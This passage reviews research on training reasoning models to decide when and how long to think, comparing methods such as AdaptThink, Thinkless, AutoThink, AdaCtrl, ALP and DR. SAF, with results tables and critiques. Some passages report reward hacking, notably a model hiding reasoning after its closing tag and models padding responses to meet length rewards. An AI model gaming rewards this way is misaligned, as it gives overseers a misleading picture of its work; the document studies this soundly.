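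A policy may not even need information about the individual problem. Suppose thinking raises the pass rate by an average of 1 point on algebra problems and 30 points on geometry problems. Under AdaptThink, a policy that thinks on every geometry problem and no algebra problems would get most of the available reward. It would lose some reward on the unusual algebra problems that need thinking, which it could recover by estimating the benefit of thinking for each problem. Whether training produces such estimates depends on how common these exceptions are and whether the model can recognize them from the question.

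## Training experiments: choosing whether to reason

A bonus for skipping the reasoning trace has no effect on a model that never skips it. Researchers call this the cold-start problem. Once they solve it, they often encounter mode collapse, in which the policy drifts into always thinking or never thinking and stops sampling the alternative. Developers have found several ways to solve both problems, and the resulting models show what the choice to think or not correlates with after training.

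### Why an ordinary reasoning model never learns to skip

AdaptThink's training run uses 16 responses to each of about 40,000 problems, or 640,000 in all. If the original model skipped the trace once in 100,000 responses (a hypothetical rate), it would skip only about six times in the run. Nearly every group of 16 would contain only thinking responses. GRPO would compare these with one another, and the bonus for skipping would almost never apply.

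Zhang and colleagues tested this by training the same model with ordinary GRPO. Its average response on MATH500 shrank to about 3,500 tokens, because the model learned to avoid responses that ran past the token limit. Responses then slowly grew longer again. With AdaptThink's forced samples, the average fell below 2,000 tokens.

### AdaptThink: half of the samples in each mode

Forcing the first token means that the samples no longer come from the policy being trained. AdaptThink corrects for this by weighting each sample by the policy's probability of its first token, divided by the forced probability of 0.5. Suppose the policy skips reasoning with a probability of 0.001. In 1,000 samples, ordinary sampling would give about one response that skips reasoning, with a weight of 1. Forced sampling gives 500, each with a weight of 0.002, so the total weight is the same. The average update is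 also the same, but it draws on 500 responses, spread over about 60 problems, instead of one.

Clipping then limits the penalty on the rarer mode. AdaptThink's clipping limit is 0.2, so a response with a negative advantage has no effect on the first token while that token's weight is below 0.8. By the formula, wrong answers given without thinking don't push the policy back toward thinking until it skips thinking at least 40% of the time. Right answers with a positive advantage still push it toward skipping.

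Zhang and colleagues trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 40,000 mathematics problems from DeepScaleR, a public collection that includes old AIME questions. The bonus δ was 0.05. One pass through the problems took 314 steps. The team kept the smaller model from step 300 and the larger one from step 150, where they judged accuracy and length to be well balanced. They also tested both models on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

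| Model and benchmark | Original accuracy, thinking | Original accuracy, no thinking | Accuracy after training | Average tokens, before and after | Traces skipped after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 79.0% | 69.8% | 83.1% | 978 → 480 | 86.9% |
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 80.6% | 67.2% | 82.0% | 4,887 → 1,782 | 76.8% |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 29.4% | 14.0% | 31.0% | 12,073 → 6,679 | 40.4% |
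| 1.5B, MMLU | 35.7% | 20.6% | 42.2% | 1,724 → 1,055 | 16.4% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 87.9% | 85.1% | 91.0% | 682 → 309 | 99.6% |
| 7B, MATH500 | 90.2% | 80.6% | 92.0% | 3,674 → 1,875 | 76.6% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 53.5% | 24.2% | 55.6% | 10,306 → 8,599 | 6.3% |
| 7B, MMLU | 63.4% | 51.2% | 63.6% | 1,257 → 856 | 16.4% |

On average across the three mathematics benchmarks, responses became 53.0% shorter for the 1.5B model and 40.1% shorter for the 7B model, while accuracy rose by 2.4 and 2.3 points respectively. Both models skipped thinking most often on GSM8K and least often on AIME. Within MATH500, they used thinking more often on harder problems.

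The accuracy gains are weak evidence of how well the models chose when to reason. Extra training on mathematics problems alone can raise accuracy, and a competing method that penalized length but never skipped the reasoning trace gained 2.0 points on the 1.5B model. The trained 1.5B model also scored higher on GSM8K than the original did in either mode, which suggests that its direct answers improved. The original model's accuracies are therefore only a rough guide to how much thinking would have helped the trained model.

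Showing a model examples of good choices worked less well. Zhang and colleagues measured pass rates with and without reasoning on every training problem, kept correct responses from each mode whose pass rate was at least as high as the other's, and fine-tuned the models on those responses. The resulting 1.5B model skipped reasoning in only 8.8% of responses on GSM8K but 21.0% on the harder AIME, and its average accuracy fell by 5.1 points.

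### How the bonus changes the skipping rate

Zhang and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model with six values of δ. These runs are the clearest evidence that the trainer partly decides how often the model skips reasoning.

| δ | Skipped on GSM8K | Skipped on MATH500 | Skipped on AIME 2024 | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average accuracy change | Average length change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.4% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 34.8% | +5.5 | −32.8% |
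| 0.01 | 55.6% | 67.0% | 19.8% | 32.5% | +2.8 | −36.1% |
| 0.02 | 75.7% | 62.6% | 21.3% | 31.3% | +2.9 | −38.6% |
| 0.05 | 86.9% | 76.8% | 40.4% | 31.0% | +2.4 | −53.0% |
| 0.075 | 71.8% | 84.2% | 64.2% | 29.2% | +1.2 | −52.4% |
| 0.1 | 91.7% | 90.4% | 83.5% | 26.7% | −0.5 | −64.5% |

On the same 30 AIME problems, the same starting model skipped 0.2% of reasoning traces after training with no bonus for skipping and 83.5% after training with a bonus (δ) of 0.1. It can't have become more confident about olympiad problems, because its accuracy on them fell with each increase in δ. Anyone interpreting a skipped trace as a sign of confidence would first need to know the size of the bonus.

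Even without a bonus, the model skipped the reasoning trace on 70.4% of GSM8K problems and half of MATH500 problems. The accuracy reward alone was enough to make it skip traces on easier problems, perhaps because long traces give a small model more chances to make a mistake or reach the length limit.

Dividing the accuracy lost by the extra traces skipped gives a rough measure of how well the policy chose which traces to skip. Compared with the run without a bonus, the run with a bonus of 0.1 skipped 83.3 percentage points more traces on AIME and lost 8.1 points of accuracy, or about 0.10 correct answers per extra skip. The figure is the same on GSM8K, but on MATH500 it is about 0.19, nearly twice the bonus. A policy that could tell exactly where thinking helps would never accept a loss larger than the bonus. However, these are separate training runs whose answers within each mode also differ,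 so the calculation can't isolate the choice of mode. GSM8K's skipping rate also rises and falls as δ increases, which suggests that a difference of 15 points between two runs may be due to chance.

### Thinkless: two control tokens

In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) dealt with the cold start before reinforcement learning. They gave the model two control tokens, one to start a short response and one to start a long reasoning trace. For each question in a warm-up set, they collected a long solution from DeepSeek-R1 and a short one from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small model tuned for concise mathematics. They put the matching control token before each solution and used these examples to fine-tune the same 1.5B distilled model that AdaptThink used. Because every question came with both kinds of solution, the model started reinforcement learning with a similar chance of writing either.

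The reward is 1 for a right short answer, $1-\gamma$ for a right long answer and −1 for any wrong answer, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If the pass rates are $p_{\text{short}}$ and $p_{\text{long}}$, the average rewards are $2p_{\text{short}}-1$ and $(2-\gamma)\,p_{\text{long}}-1$. A short response therefore pays when

$$p_{\text{short}} > \left(1-\frac{\gamma}{2}\right) p_{\text{long}}$$

With ordinary GRPO, this set-up collapsed. Within 120 updates, fewer than 10 of the 1,024 responses sampled in each update were long, and the model gave short answers to easy and hard questions alike. Fang and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's division by response length, which also makes wrong responses longer. Each response has only one control token, so in a response of 10,000 tokens it gets about a twentieth of the weight it gets in a response of 500, and updates from short responses dominate how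 the model learns to choose a mode.

That explanation seems incomplete. GRPO measures each reward against the group's average, so if the short responses to a problem score below average, the long ones score above it. Both then push the policy toward thinking, and unequal weights change only how hard each one pushes. Differences between problems could explain a shift toward short answers. After one version of the warm-up, forced short responses averaged 449 tokens on GSM8K and 3,807 on AIME. At those lengths, and with advantages of equal size, a correct short response on GSM8K would push the policy toward short answers more than eight times as hard as an incorrect one on AIME would push it away. The model uses the same parameters for both problems, so the stronger push could make it favor short answers on hard problems too.

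Fang and colleagues' correction, Decoupled GRPO, gives the control token its own fixed weight. Writing $\mathcal{L}_0$ for the control token's term and $\mathcal{L}_t$ for those of the $T$ tokens after it, each response contributes

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_0 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_t$$

With $\alpha$ set to 0.001, the choice of mode has the same weight regardless of response length. In this setting, the model used the thinking mode more often at first, because long responses were more accurate, and then less often as its short answers improved. The accuracy of the long responses fell in the second half of training. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the model sending harder questions to that mode, not to worse reasoning.

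With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the model settled on a mode much sooner. Fang and colleagues warn that it may then assign a problem to the long mode because its short answers are poor at the start, before training can improve them. In that case, the policy only classifies problems by the model's early accuracy.

The finished Thinkless model used a long trace on 13.3% of GSM8K problems, 51.6% of MATH500 and all of AIME 2024. It matched the original model's accuracy on GSM8K and AIME to within a point, but lost 4.2 points on MATH500. AdaptThink trained the same starting model on the same 40,000 problems and skipped 40.4% of traces on AIME 2024. The training methods differ in several ways, but the rewards alone give reason to expect a gap. Thinkless's condition for using a long trace depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, so raising a pass rate from 2% to 4% always justifies one. Under AdaptThink's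 reward, that two-point gain is too small to justify a long trace.

Fang and colleagues compared their model, Thinkless, with a router, a separate 7B model that read each question and decided whether to send it to a reasoning model. The router chose thinking for only 46.7% of AIME problems, and accuracy was 16.7%, compared with 27.3% for Thinkless. They conclude that a router lacks knowledge of the model it serves. However, Thinkless had 600 steps of feedback on which questions needed a long trace, and the router didn't get the same training. An outside model with that feedback might do as well, in which case the useful information would be in the question.

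They also call the policy "well-calibrated", citing a histogram of the probability of thinking across MATH500 and examples in which plain arithmetic gets a probability near 0 and a problem with several conditions gets one near 1. This evidence shows that the probability of thinking varies with the kind of question. Showing calibration would require comparing that probability with how often the model is right.

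### AutoThink: an ellipsis and staged rewards

*Learning When to Think* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) avoids the cold start by adding three dots after the opening tag in the prompt. Without any training, the 1.5B distilled model then sometimes closed the tag immediately and sometimes wrote a full trace. Across five mathematics benchmarks, its average response length fell from 10,633 tokens to 7,453, and its accuracy fell from 48.6% to 44.2%.

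Tu and colleagues sorted MATH500 problems into eight difficulty levels by the model's own pass rate over 16 attempts with the usual prompt. Before reinforcement learning, the model skipped reasoning about equally often at every level. Adding an instruction to decide "based on the difficulty of the question" made no meaningful difference. If the model had a usable signal of its own likely failure, neither the dots nor the instruction made it use that signal when choosing whether to reason. After reinforcement learning, it skipped reasoning less often on problems the original model had failed more often.

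Their method, AutoThink, got there in three stages. Its basic reward for each response depends on both mode and correctness:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With thinking | +1 | 0 |
| Without thinking | +2 | −1 |

Used alone from the start, this reward made the 1.5B model collapse into always thinking. Adding a preference for short correct answers made it collapse into never thinking. The first stage therefore lowers the reward for whichever mode is more common in a batch. If 90% of the responses in a batch use thinking, a correct answer with thinking earns 0.2 instead of 1 and a wrong one earns −0.8 instead of 0, while the rewards without thinking don't change. The share of thinking responses settled at 54% after 200 steps.

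The second stage drops the balancing and keeps the basic reward, with a longer token limit. The third adds a small reward term that favors shorter right answers and longer wrong ones, so a link between length and error in the finished model would partly result from the reward design. The full sequence brought the 1.5B model to 51.7% accuracy with 5,108 tokens per response. Without the second stage, accuracy was 47.6%.

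The basic reward also changes what skipping means. If the pass rate is $p_{\text{skip}}$ without thinking and $p_{\text{think}}$ with it, the average rewards are $3p_{\text{skip}}-1$ and $p_{\text{think}}$. Skipping pays only when

$$p_{\text{skip}} > \frac{1+p_{\text{think}}}{3}$$

A direct answer must therefore have at least a one-in-three chance of being right, even on a problem where thinking is useless. On an olympiad problem with pass rates of 2% and 4% in the two modes, AutoThink's reward favors thinking, while AdaptThink's favors skipping it. Because AutoThink penalizes wrong direct answers, the choice of mode depends more on how likely a direct answer is to be right.

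The trained model's choice of whether to think predicted whether it would answer correctly. On MATH500, it was right in 90.1% of responses without thinking and 56.4% of responses with thinking. Its overall accuracy of 84.0% implies that it chose to think about 18% of the time, so its choice predicts correctness with an AUROC of about 0.69. But this calculation pools easy and hard problems, so a policy that only recognized hard question types would also score above 0.5.

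A skipped reasoning trace is weaker evidence that the model skipped reasoning in AutoThink than in AdaptThink. When Tu and colleagues forced the trained 1.5B AutoThink model to close its thinking tag immediately, its responses still averaged 4,722 tokens, against 5,108 when it could choose whether to think, and accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. Before training, the no-thinking prompt had produced 2,528 tokens and lowered accuracy by about 11 points. The model had learned to reason after the closing tag. Tu and colleagues acknowledge this as reward hacking, meaning that a model earns the reward without doing what its designers wanted. AdaptThink shows less of it. When its 7B model skipped the trace, its responses averaged 426 tokens, against 341 for the original model's direct answers to the same problems, and 4.2% of its responses contained words such as "Wait", up from 0.9%.

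### AdaCtrl: the model writes its own difficulty tag

The methods above reward a choice of mode, and researchers have to guess what that choice expresses. *AdaCtrl* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a model to begin each response with "[Easy]" or "[Hard]" and rewarded it when the tag agreed with the model's own pass rate. Of the four methods, this comes closest to training self-assessment directly.

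AdaCtrl begins with Qwen2.5-Instruct models, which rarely write long traces, so its cold start runs the other way. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned them on 4,000 problems with short solutions marked "[Easy]" and 4,000 with long DeepSeek-R1 solutions marked "[Hard]". The labels came from the difficulty ratings in DeepMATH, the dataset that supplied the problems. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes 16 responses to each problem, and the algorithm labels the problem easy if more than 62.5% of them are right. The reward is

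$$r = r_o + 0.5\, r_f + 0.5\, r_l$$

where $r_o$ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $r_f$ is 1 if the tag matches the label, 0 if it doesn't and −1 if there is no tag. The length term $r_l$ applies only to responses tagged "[Easy]", and runs from almost 1 for a very short response down to 0 for the longest in the group.

The length term weakens the incentive to tag hard problems correctly. Suppose a problem is labeled hard and the longest response in the group has 16,000 tokens. The right tag earns 0.5. A 1,000-token response with the wrong tag "[Easy]" loses that 0.5 but earns 0.495 for being short. Because these rewards are nearly equal, the tag on hard problems should depend mainly on whether thinking raises the chance of a correct answer. The tag also affects the pass rate it is supposed to predict, because responses tagged "[Hard]" have longer traces and are often more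 accurate.

Fine-tuning on the difficulty ratings did not teach the 7B model to judge which problems it could solve. After that stage, it solved about 10% of the problems in AIME 2024 and 2025 but tagged between 75% and 82% of them "[Easy]". After reinforcement learning, its tags tracked its pass rate well across whole benchmarks. It tagged "[Hard]" more than 98% of the AIME problems, where its accuracy was about 20%; 23.8% of MATH500, where its accuracy was 74.0%; and under 1% of GSM8K, where its accuracy was 91.0%.

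Within a benchmark, the match is harder to establish. The model tagged only three of its 240 responses to AIME 2024 "[Easy]", though 51 were right and some of those probably came from problems it solves reliably. On GSM8K, about 9% of its answers were wrong, ten times the share tagged "[Hard]". These tags are not necessarily mistakes, since a problem the model solves 70% of the time still counts as easy. But the model could also be recognizing a benchmark's style and tagging everything in that style alike.

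The mixed set, MATH500, offers better evidence that the model chooses problem by problem. When Huang and colleagues forced the 7B model to use "[Easy]" throughout, it scored 70.8%. Forcing "[Hard]" gave 71.2%, and letting the model choose gave 74.0%. For the 14B model, the scores were 75.4%, 74.4% and 79.2%. Random tags would have scored close to the forced ones, so the model's choices seem to contain information about which mode suits a given problem. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the 7B result is weak on its own. Forcing a tag may also lower accuracy because the model has had little practice with some pairings, such as writing a long trace for a simple problem.

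The trainer sets the boundary here too. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold from 62.5% to 37.5%, the average MATH500 response shrank from 3,196 to 2,182 tokens and accuracy barely changed.

### Skipping rates and the model's own ability

On the hard problems of AIME 2024, AdaptThink's 1.5B model skipped 40.4% of traces, while its stronger 7B model skipped only 6.3%. The 1.5B model's direct answers had originally been right only 14.0% of the time. If a model skipped the trace because it expected to be right, the 7B model should have skipped more often than the 1.5B model.

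The accuracy gained from thinking better explains when each model skips it. Before training, thinking raised the 1.5B model's AIME accuracy by 15.4 points and the 7B model's by 29.3. The smaller model probably fails many of these problems either way, so the bonus makes skipping worthwhile, whereas the larger model would lose more accuracy by skipping. The GSM8K results also fit this explanation, since the 7B model gained less from thinking than the 1.5B model (2.8 points against 9.2) and skipped it more often. This explanation is an inference from averages, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it. The 1.5B results also come from step 300 of training and the 7B results from step 150, so the 7B model may have had less time to learn to skip on AIME.

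On MMLU, by contrast, the two models skipped 16.43% and 16.41% of traces, though their direct accuracy had been 20.6% and 51.2%. They would be unlikely to skip equally often if each relied on an estimate of its own chance of being right. More likely, both respond to something in the question, such as its subject or format. But thinking had raised their accuracy by similar amounts, 15.1 and 12.2 points, so equal skipping also fits a policy that tracks the benefit of thinking. Checking whether the models skip the same questions would help distinguish these explanations, especially on questions where only one model benefits from a trace.

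Comparing benchmarks within one model makes the first explanation more plausible. Thinking raised the 1.5B model's score by nearly as much on MATH500 (13.4 points) as on MMLU (15.1 points), but the model skipped thinking on 76.8% of MATH500 problems and only 16.4% of MMLU questions. The 7B model shows the same pattern, with gains of 9.6 points on MATH500 and 12.2 on MMLU. These averages can hide differences, since a gain concentrated in a few problems leaves more room for skipping than one spread over many. Still, the simplest explanation is that both models learned to skip thinking on the kind of math problem they had trained on, and mostly kept thinking on everything else as they had before.

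### Larger models and other subjects

The 2026 results from AdaCtrl extend the pattern to a somewhat larger model and to another model family. Its 14B version averaged 15,173 tokens on AIME 2024, close to its length when forced to use "[Hard]", and 316 on GSM8K, close to its length when forced to use "[Easy]". A version based on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16,630 tokens on AIME 2024 and 882 on GSM8K. Both versions made the same coarse distinction between hard and easy benchmarks. The results don't repeat the comparison that matters most for self-knowledge, which tests whether models of different ability, given the same questions, make choices that follow their own pass rates.

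All four of AdaCtrl's benchmarks are mathematical, so evidence about other subjects comes from the 2025 experiments. Besides AdaptThink's MMLU test, Tu and colleagues ran their 1.5B model on MMLU, on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Average accuracy was 36.5%, compared with 36.6% before training, and responses were 39% shorter. The reduction in length therefore carries over to subjects outside the training data, but these averages don't show whether the model skips reasoning on the right questions in those subjects.

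Tu and colleagues also tried the ellipsis prompt on Qwen3-8B, a newer model, without further training. It reasoned on 96.9% of MATH500 problems but only 87.5% of the much harder AIME problems. Like the 1.5B model's flat skipping rates, this suggests that models have to be trained to choose sensibly whether to reason. The largest model in these experiments has 14 billion parameters, so the question remains open for much larger ones.

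## Training experiments: choosing how long to reason

Some training schemes give more reward the shorter the reasoning trace is, instead of having the model choose between two modes. This mainly trains the model to decide when to stop.

The simplest schemes apply one penalty formula to every problem. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, gave wrong answers a reward of 0 and correct ones a reward of

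$$1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{length} - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)$$

The mean and standard deviation come from the correct responses to the same problem, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps the penalty between 0 and $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, a correct response of average length gets a reward of 0.90, and one that is two standard deviations longer gets 0.82. After 100 training steps, a 7B model used about 50% fewer tokens on GSM8K, 30% fewer on MATH and 16% fewer on AIME 2024, with little change in accuracy. The reduction was largest on the easiest problems, although the formula has no term for difficulty.

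The formula may explain part of this. Only correct answers incur the penalty, so on a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, nine in ten responses are not penalized. Averaged over all responses, the pressure to shorten responses rises with the pass rate, much as it does in ALP's formula.

In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) let the user set the length instead. The prompt ends with an instruction such as "Think for N tokens", and training rewards the model for answering correctly and keeping to N. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), which describes another model trained with the same rewards, states that L1's developers drew N at random from 100 to 4,000. Because the user chooses the length, it can't show what the model expected. Learning to follow length requests also removed nearly all of the difference in length between hard and easy problems. When Xiang and colleagues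 tested L1's exact-length version, it used 1.01 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, compared with 2.41 times for the model it started from.

### ALP: cheaper tokens on hard problems

ALP penalizes each token more heavily on problems that the model solves more often. Xiang and colleagues used it to train DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model that had already been through reinforcement learning on mathematics, for 100 steps. They sorted test problems by each model's solve rate and compared its average response length on the hardest 30% with that on the easiest 30%. The ratio was 5.35 for the ALP model and 4.57 for a published model trained with Arora and Zanette's penalty, so a penalty that does not use the solve rate can produce most of the effect. The two models had different training data and settings, which makes the remaining gap hard to interpret.

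ALP cut the model's average token use from 2,326 to 646 on MATH500 and from 3,906 to 2,254 on AIME, while accuracy went from 81% to 80% and from 22% to 24%. Difficult problems received a larger share of the tokens, but the model still used fewer tokens on all of them than before. ALP therefore did not move the saved tokens to difficult problems, as Xiang and colleagues claim it does.

The tests also stopped every response at 4,096 tokens. The original model's AIME average was close to that limit, so many of its responses would probably have run longer. The limit lowers the original model's ratio and makes ALP's improvement look bigger. It also makes another result harder to interpret. The ALP model used about 500 tokens on the MATH500 problems it solved most reliably and nearly 3,000 on those it usually failed. But a response that reaches the limit without an answer counts as wrong, so a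 problem can look hard because the responses to it were long.

Xiang and colleagues suggest that the model has developed "genuine difficulty calibration". But only the training algorithm has access to the solve rate. The trained model could set its reasoning length based on the problem's topic or wording, or on a contradiction in its own work.

Results from a second starting model give some reason to doubt that length directly measures expected success. After ALP training, DeepScaleR-1.5B solved 24% of AIME problems with an average of 2,254 tokens, while the 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 25% with an average of 3,331. Because the solve rates were so close, the penalties per token were probably similar too, so the difference in length more likely comes from tendencies the models had before ALP training. A trace of 3,000 tokens may therefore correspond to different chances of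 success in the two models, even if length ranks problems well within each.

The experiments also fit the earlier explanation that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies ALP's small penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.00000001, a 4,096-token response loses at most 0.00004 in reward. The distilled model's average response length on MATH500 still fell from 2,804 tokens to 1,063, and a penalty ten times larger reduced it only to 679. The 4,096-token training window also encouraged short responses, so the division may not explain the whole reduction.

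ALP also changed the content of the traces. Responses became about half as long, but words such as "check" and "verify" fell by two-thirds, from 7.1 to 2.4 per response, and signs of backtracking such as "wait" fell from 34.9 to 13.3. Checking therefore declined more than other reasoning did. This saves tokens when the first answer is right, but it also removes steps that might have revealed an error.

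### AdapThink: no length pressure on the hardest problems

Xu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *AdapThink*, also leave the success estimate to the training algorithm. (Despite the name, their method is unrelated to AdaptThink.) The algorithm calculates $\varphi$, the share of correct responses in a group. If this is below a threshold $\varphi_{\text{thr}}$, set at 0.1 for mathematics, only correctness earns a reward. Otherwise each response also receives

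$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{1-\varphi}{1-\varphi_{\text{thr}}}\right)\left[\frac{\mu_\ell-\ell}{\mu_\ell}+\frac{\mu_r-r}{\mu_r}\right]$$

with the result limited to between −1 and 1. Here $\ell$ is the response's length and $r$ is the number of 256-token segments in which a separate classifier detects reflection, such as rechecking a step. The averages $\mu_\ell$ and $\mu_r$ cover only responses with the same correctness, so the formula compares right answers with right answers and wrong with wrong. A response that is 20% below average on both counts earns an extra 0.40 if the whole group is correct, 0.26 if half of it is, and nothing if only a tenth is.

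Accuracy across four mathematics benchmarks rose by 6.59 points for a 1.5B model and 6.12 points for a 7B model. Reasoning length fell by 33% and 29% on these benchmarks, although the abstract gives the reduction as 17.1% to 21.4%. The 1.5B model's reduction was similar on MATH500 (34%) and the harder AIME 2024 (30%), so weighting by success rate did little to shift its reasoning toward harder problems.

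The weighting mattered more for keeping training stable. When Xu and colleagues removed it, responses became much shorter and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell late in training. They also tried penalizing particular kinds of reflection. Penalizing changes of approach, marked by words such as "alternatively", worked about as well as the full method, while penalizing words such as "wait" and "check" harmed performance. ALP's sharp cut in checking therefore looks riskier than it would from its accuracy figures alone.

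### DR. SAF: the model predicts its own success

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Aware First, Think Less*, had the model itself estimate its success. In their method, DR. SAF, the model first judges whether a problem lies within its "reasoning boundary", meaning it has fully mastered problems of that kind. The training algorithm sets the boundary at 90% accuracy over the model's sampled answers. It rewards judgments that match the measured accuracy and penalizes those that don't.

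A separate reward controls response length. If more than 90% of the sampled answers are right, responses no longer than the median correct one earn a bonus. If fewer than 10% are right, longer responses earn the bonus instead. Like the final stage of AutoThink, this second bonus builds a link between length and failure into the reward.

DR. SAF is still the most relevant of these methods to self-knowledge, because the finished model makes a prediction that researchers can check. The best check would compare each judgment with the model's pass rate on that problem. Chen and colleagues instead compare the share of problems that the model places inside its boundary with its accuracy on whole benchmarks, and show that the two get closer during training. This can happen even when the judgments are poor. Suppose a model has a 50% pass rate on each of 100 problems, so that none of them is inside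 the boundary. If the model placed a random half of them inside, that share would still equal its accuracy.

Removing the self-assessment raised the average length from 2,773 tokens to 3,220 and barely changed accuracy, which went from 75.3% to 75.0%. The self-assessment therefore seems to help the model save tokens, perhaps because it carries information about likely success, or just because a model that has written "easy" tends to continue with a short solution. Forcing the opposite assessment, as Huang and colleagues did with AdaCtrl's tags, would show how much the assessment itself controls length.

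The table compares savings on easier and harder problems. The last column shows how much each method increased the ratio of average length on AIME to average length on MATH500.

| Method and model | Source of the success estimate | Tokens saved, MATH500 | Tokens saved, AIME 2024 | Change in length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette's penalty, 7B | None | 30% | 16% | ×1.2 |
| ALP, 1.5B | Training algorithm | 72% | 42% (with AIME 2025) | ×2.1 |
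| AdapThink, 1.5B | Training algorithm | 34% | 30% | ×1.1 |
| AdapThink, 7B | Training algorithm | 35% | 22% | ×1.2 |
| DR. SAF, 7B | Model, checked against measured accuracy in training | 72% | 38% | ×2.2 |

DR. SAF has the largest shift, and ALP's shift is inflated by the 4,096-token limit. But DR. SAF combines self-assessment with a bonus for long responses on failed problems, and the averages can't separate the effects of the two.

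### Why accuracy peaks while the most common answer improves

Shortening a trace can raise accuracy as well as save tokens. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares methods and strengths of length control on three models with up to 4 billion parameters. In many comparisons, accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then leveled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best ALP version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while a version with no length penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. For the 1.5B distilled model, the peak remained when the researchers doubled the test limit to 64,000 tokens, so truncated responses don't explain it. On AIME 2025, however, accuracy was still rising at the longest lengths for both Qwen3 models.

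The researchers also sampled many responses to each problem and checked whether the most common answer was right. The most common answer kept getting more accurate at lengths where the accuracy of single responses had stalled or begun to fall. A made-up example with ten responses per problem shows how both can happen.

| Problem | Shorter policy: right answers | Shorter policy: most common wrong answer | Longer policy: right answers | Longer policy: most common wrong answer |
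|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The shorter policy gets 20 of its 30 responses right, but its most common answer to problem C is wrong. The longer policy gets 17 right, but its most common answer is right on every problem because its errors are spread over several answers. The share of responses that differ from the most common answer is 27% for the shorter policy and 43% for the longer one. The paper calls this share "mode leakage" and finds that it increases among the longest policies. Longer reasoning still makes the right answer the most common one on more problems.

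A policy that could recognize a right answer when it reached one could stop there, so letting it write more would do little harm. The extra variation in final answers suggests that these policies often fail to do this. But we can't tell from final answers alone whether a response that ended wrong had reached the right answer and abandoned it, or had never reached it.

### Gaming and collapse

A policy can also earn a length reward without using its reasoning any better, for example by padding its responses. Xu and colleagues looked for repeated 40-item sequences in responses from a model trained with L1's method and found a repetition rate of 10.8% overall and 19.8% in wrong answers. The rate was 0.3% after ordinary GRPO and 0.7% after AdapThink. When a model pads its response to reach a requested length, its token count is a poor measure of how much work it did.

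In other cases, the policy shortens its responses until it can no longer solve the problems. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with a bonus for short correct answers. Some runs also had a length term for wrong answers, with weight $\beta$. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH500 with 5,553 tokens per response.

| Weight on wrong answers ($\beta$) | Accuracy at step 1,200 | Average tokens |
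|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that penalizing the length of wrong answers makes collapse almost inevitable. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a plausible mechanism, since it would strongly reinforce the shortest wrong answers in groups with no right ones. But the runs are weaker evidence than they seem. One of the two runs without the penalty also collapsed, and if every run had an even chance of collapsing, the three with the penalty would all collapse one time in eight.

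The printed formula is also inconsistent with the explanation. It subtracts $\beta(1-\ell/L)$ from wrong answers, where $L$ is the maximum length, so longer wrong answers lose less. The explanation depends on a penalty of $\beta\ell$, under which they would lose more. If the experiments used the printed formula, the more likely cause is the bonus for short correct answers, which all five runs shared.

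ALP also penalizes tokens in wrong answers. Xiang and colleagues trained with it for only 100 steps, and the optimal-length experiments ran for at most 480, whereas Lee and colleagues saw collapse begin between steps 600 and 1,000. Longer ALP runs would show whether its reduction in tokens lasts.

The proposed safeguards rely on the training algorithm to protect accuracy, since the policies evidently can't be relied on to stop shortening their reasoning when they begin to fail. Lee and colleagues' method, ACOER, eases the pressure to shorten when accuracy drops. It cut tokens on MATH500 by 62% with accuracy close to the original model's. DR. SAF never gives a correct response a negative advantage, however long it is. Without that rule, its average accuracy fell from 75.3% to 67.9%. Zhu and Li describe a similar precaution in Light-R1, which limits the reward for shortening correct answers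 early in training.

### Beyond mathematics

In *Correct, Concise and Complete*, Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics and tested them on other subjects. They penalized each correct response by the fraction of it that came after the right answer first appeared. If the answer appears at token 400 of a 1,000-token response, the penalty is 0.6. A response that first reaches a wrong answer and corrects it at the end receives almost no penalty. The best policy would therefore stop after a right answer and continue after a wrong one. The training algorithm uses the answer key to find the right answer, but the finished model has to judge without the key whether its answer is right.

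With the milder version of this training, Qwen3-8B used 36% fewer tokens on MATH500, 30% fewer on everyday reasoning questions and about 25% fewer on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. It saved only 11% on programming and 12% on questions about long documents, and its accuracy on both fell by less than two points. Rakotonirina and colleagues attribute the smaller savings to training mainly on mathematics. They also noticed that the trained model checked its work with a second method less often.

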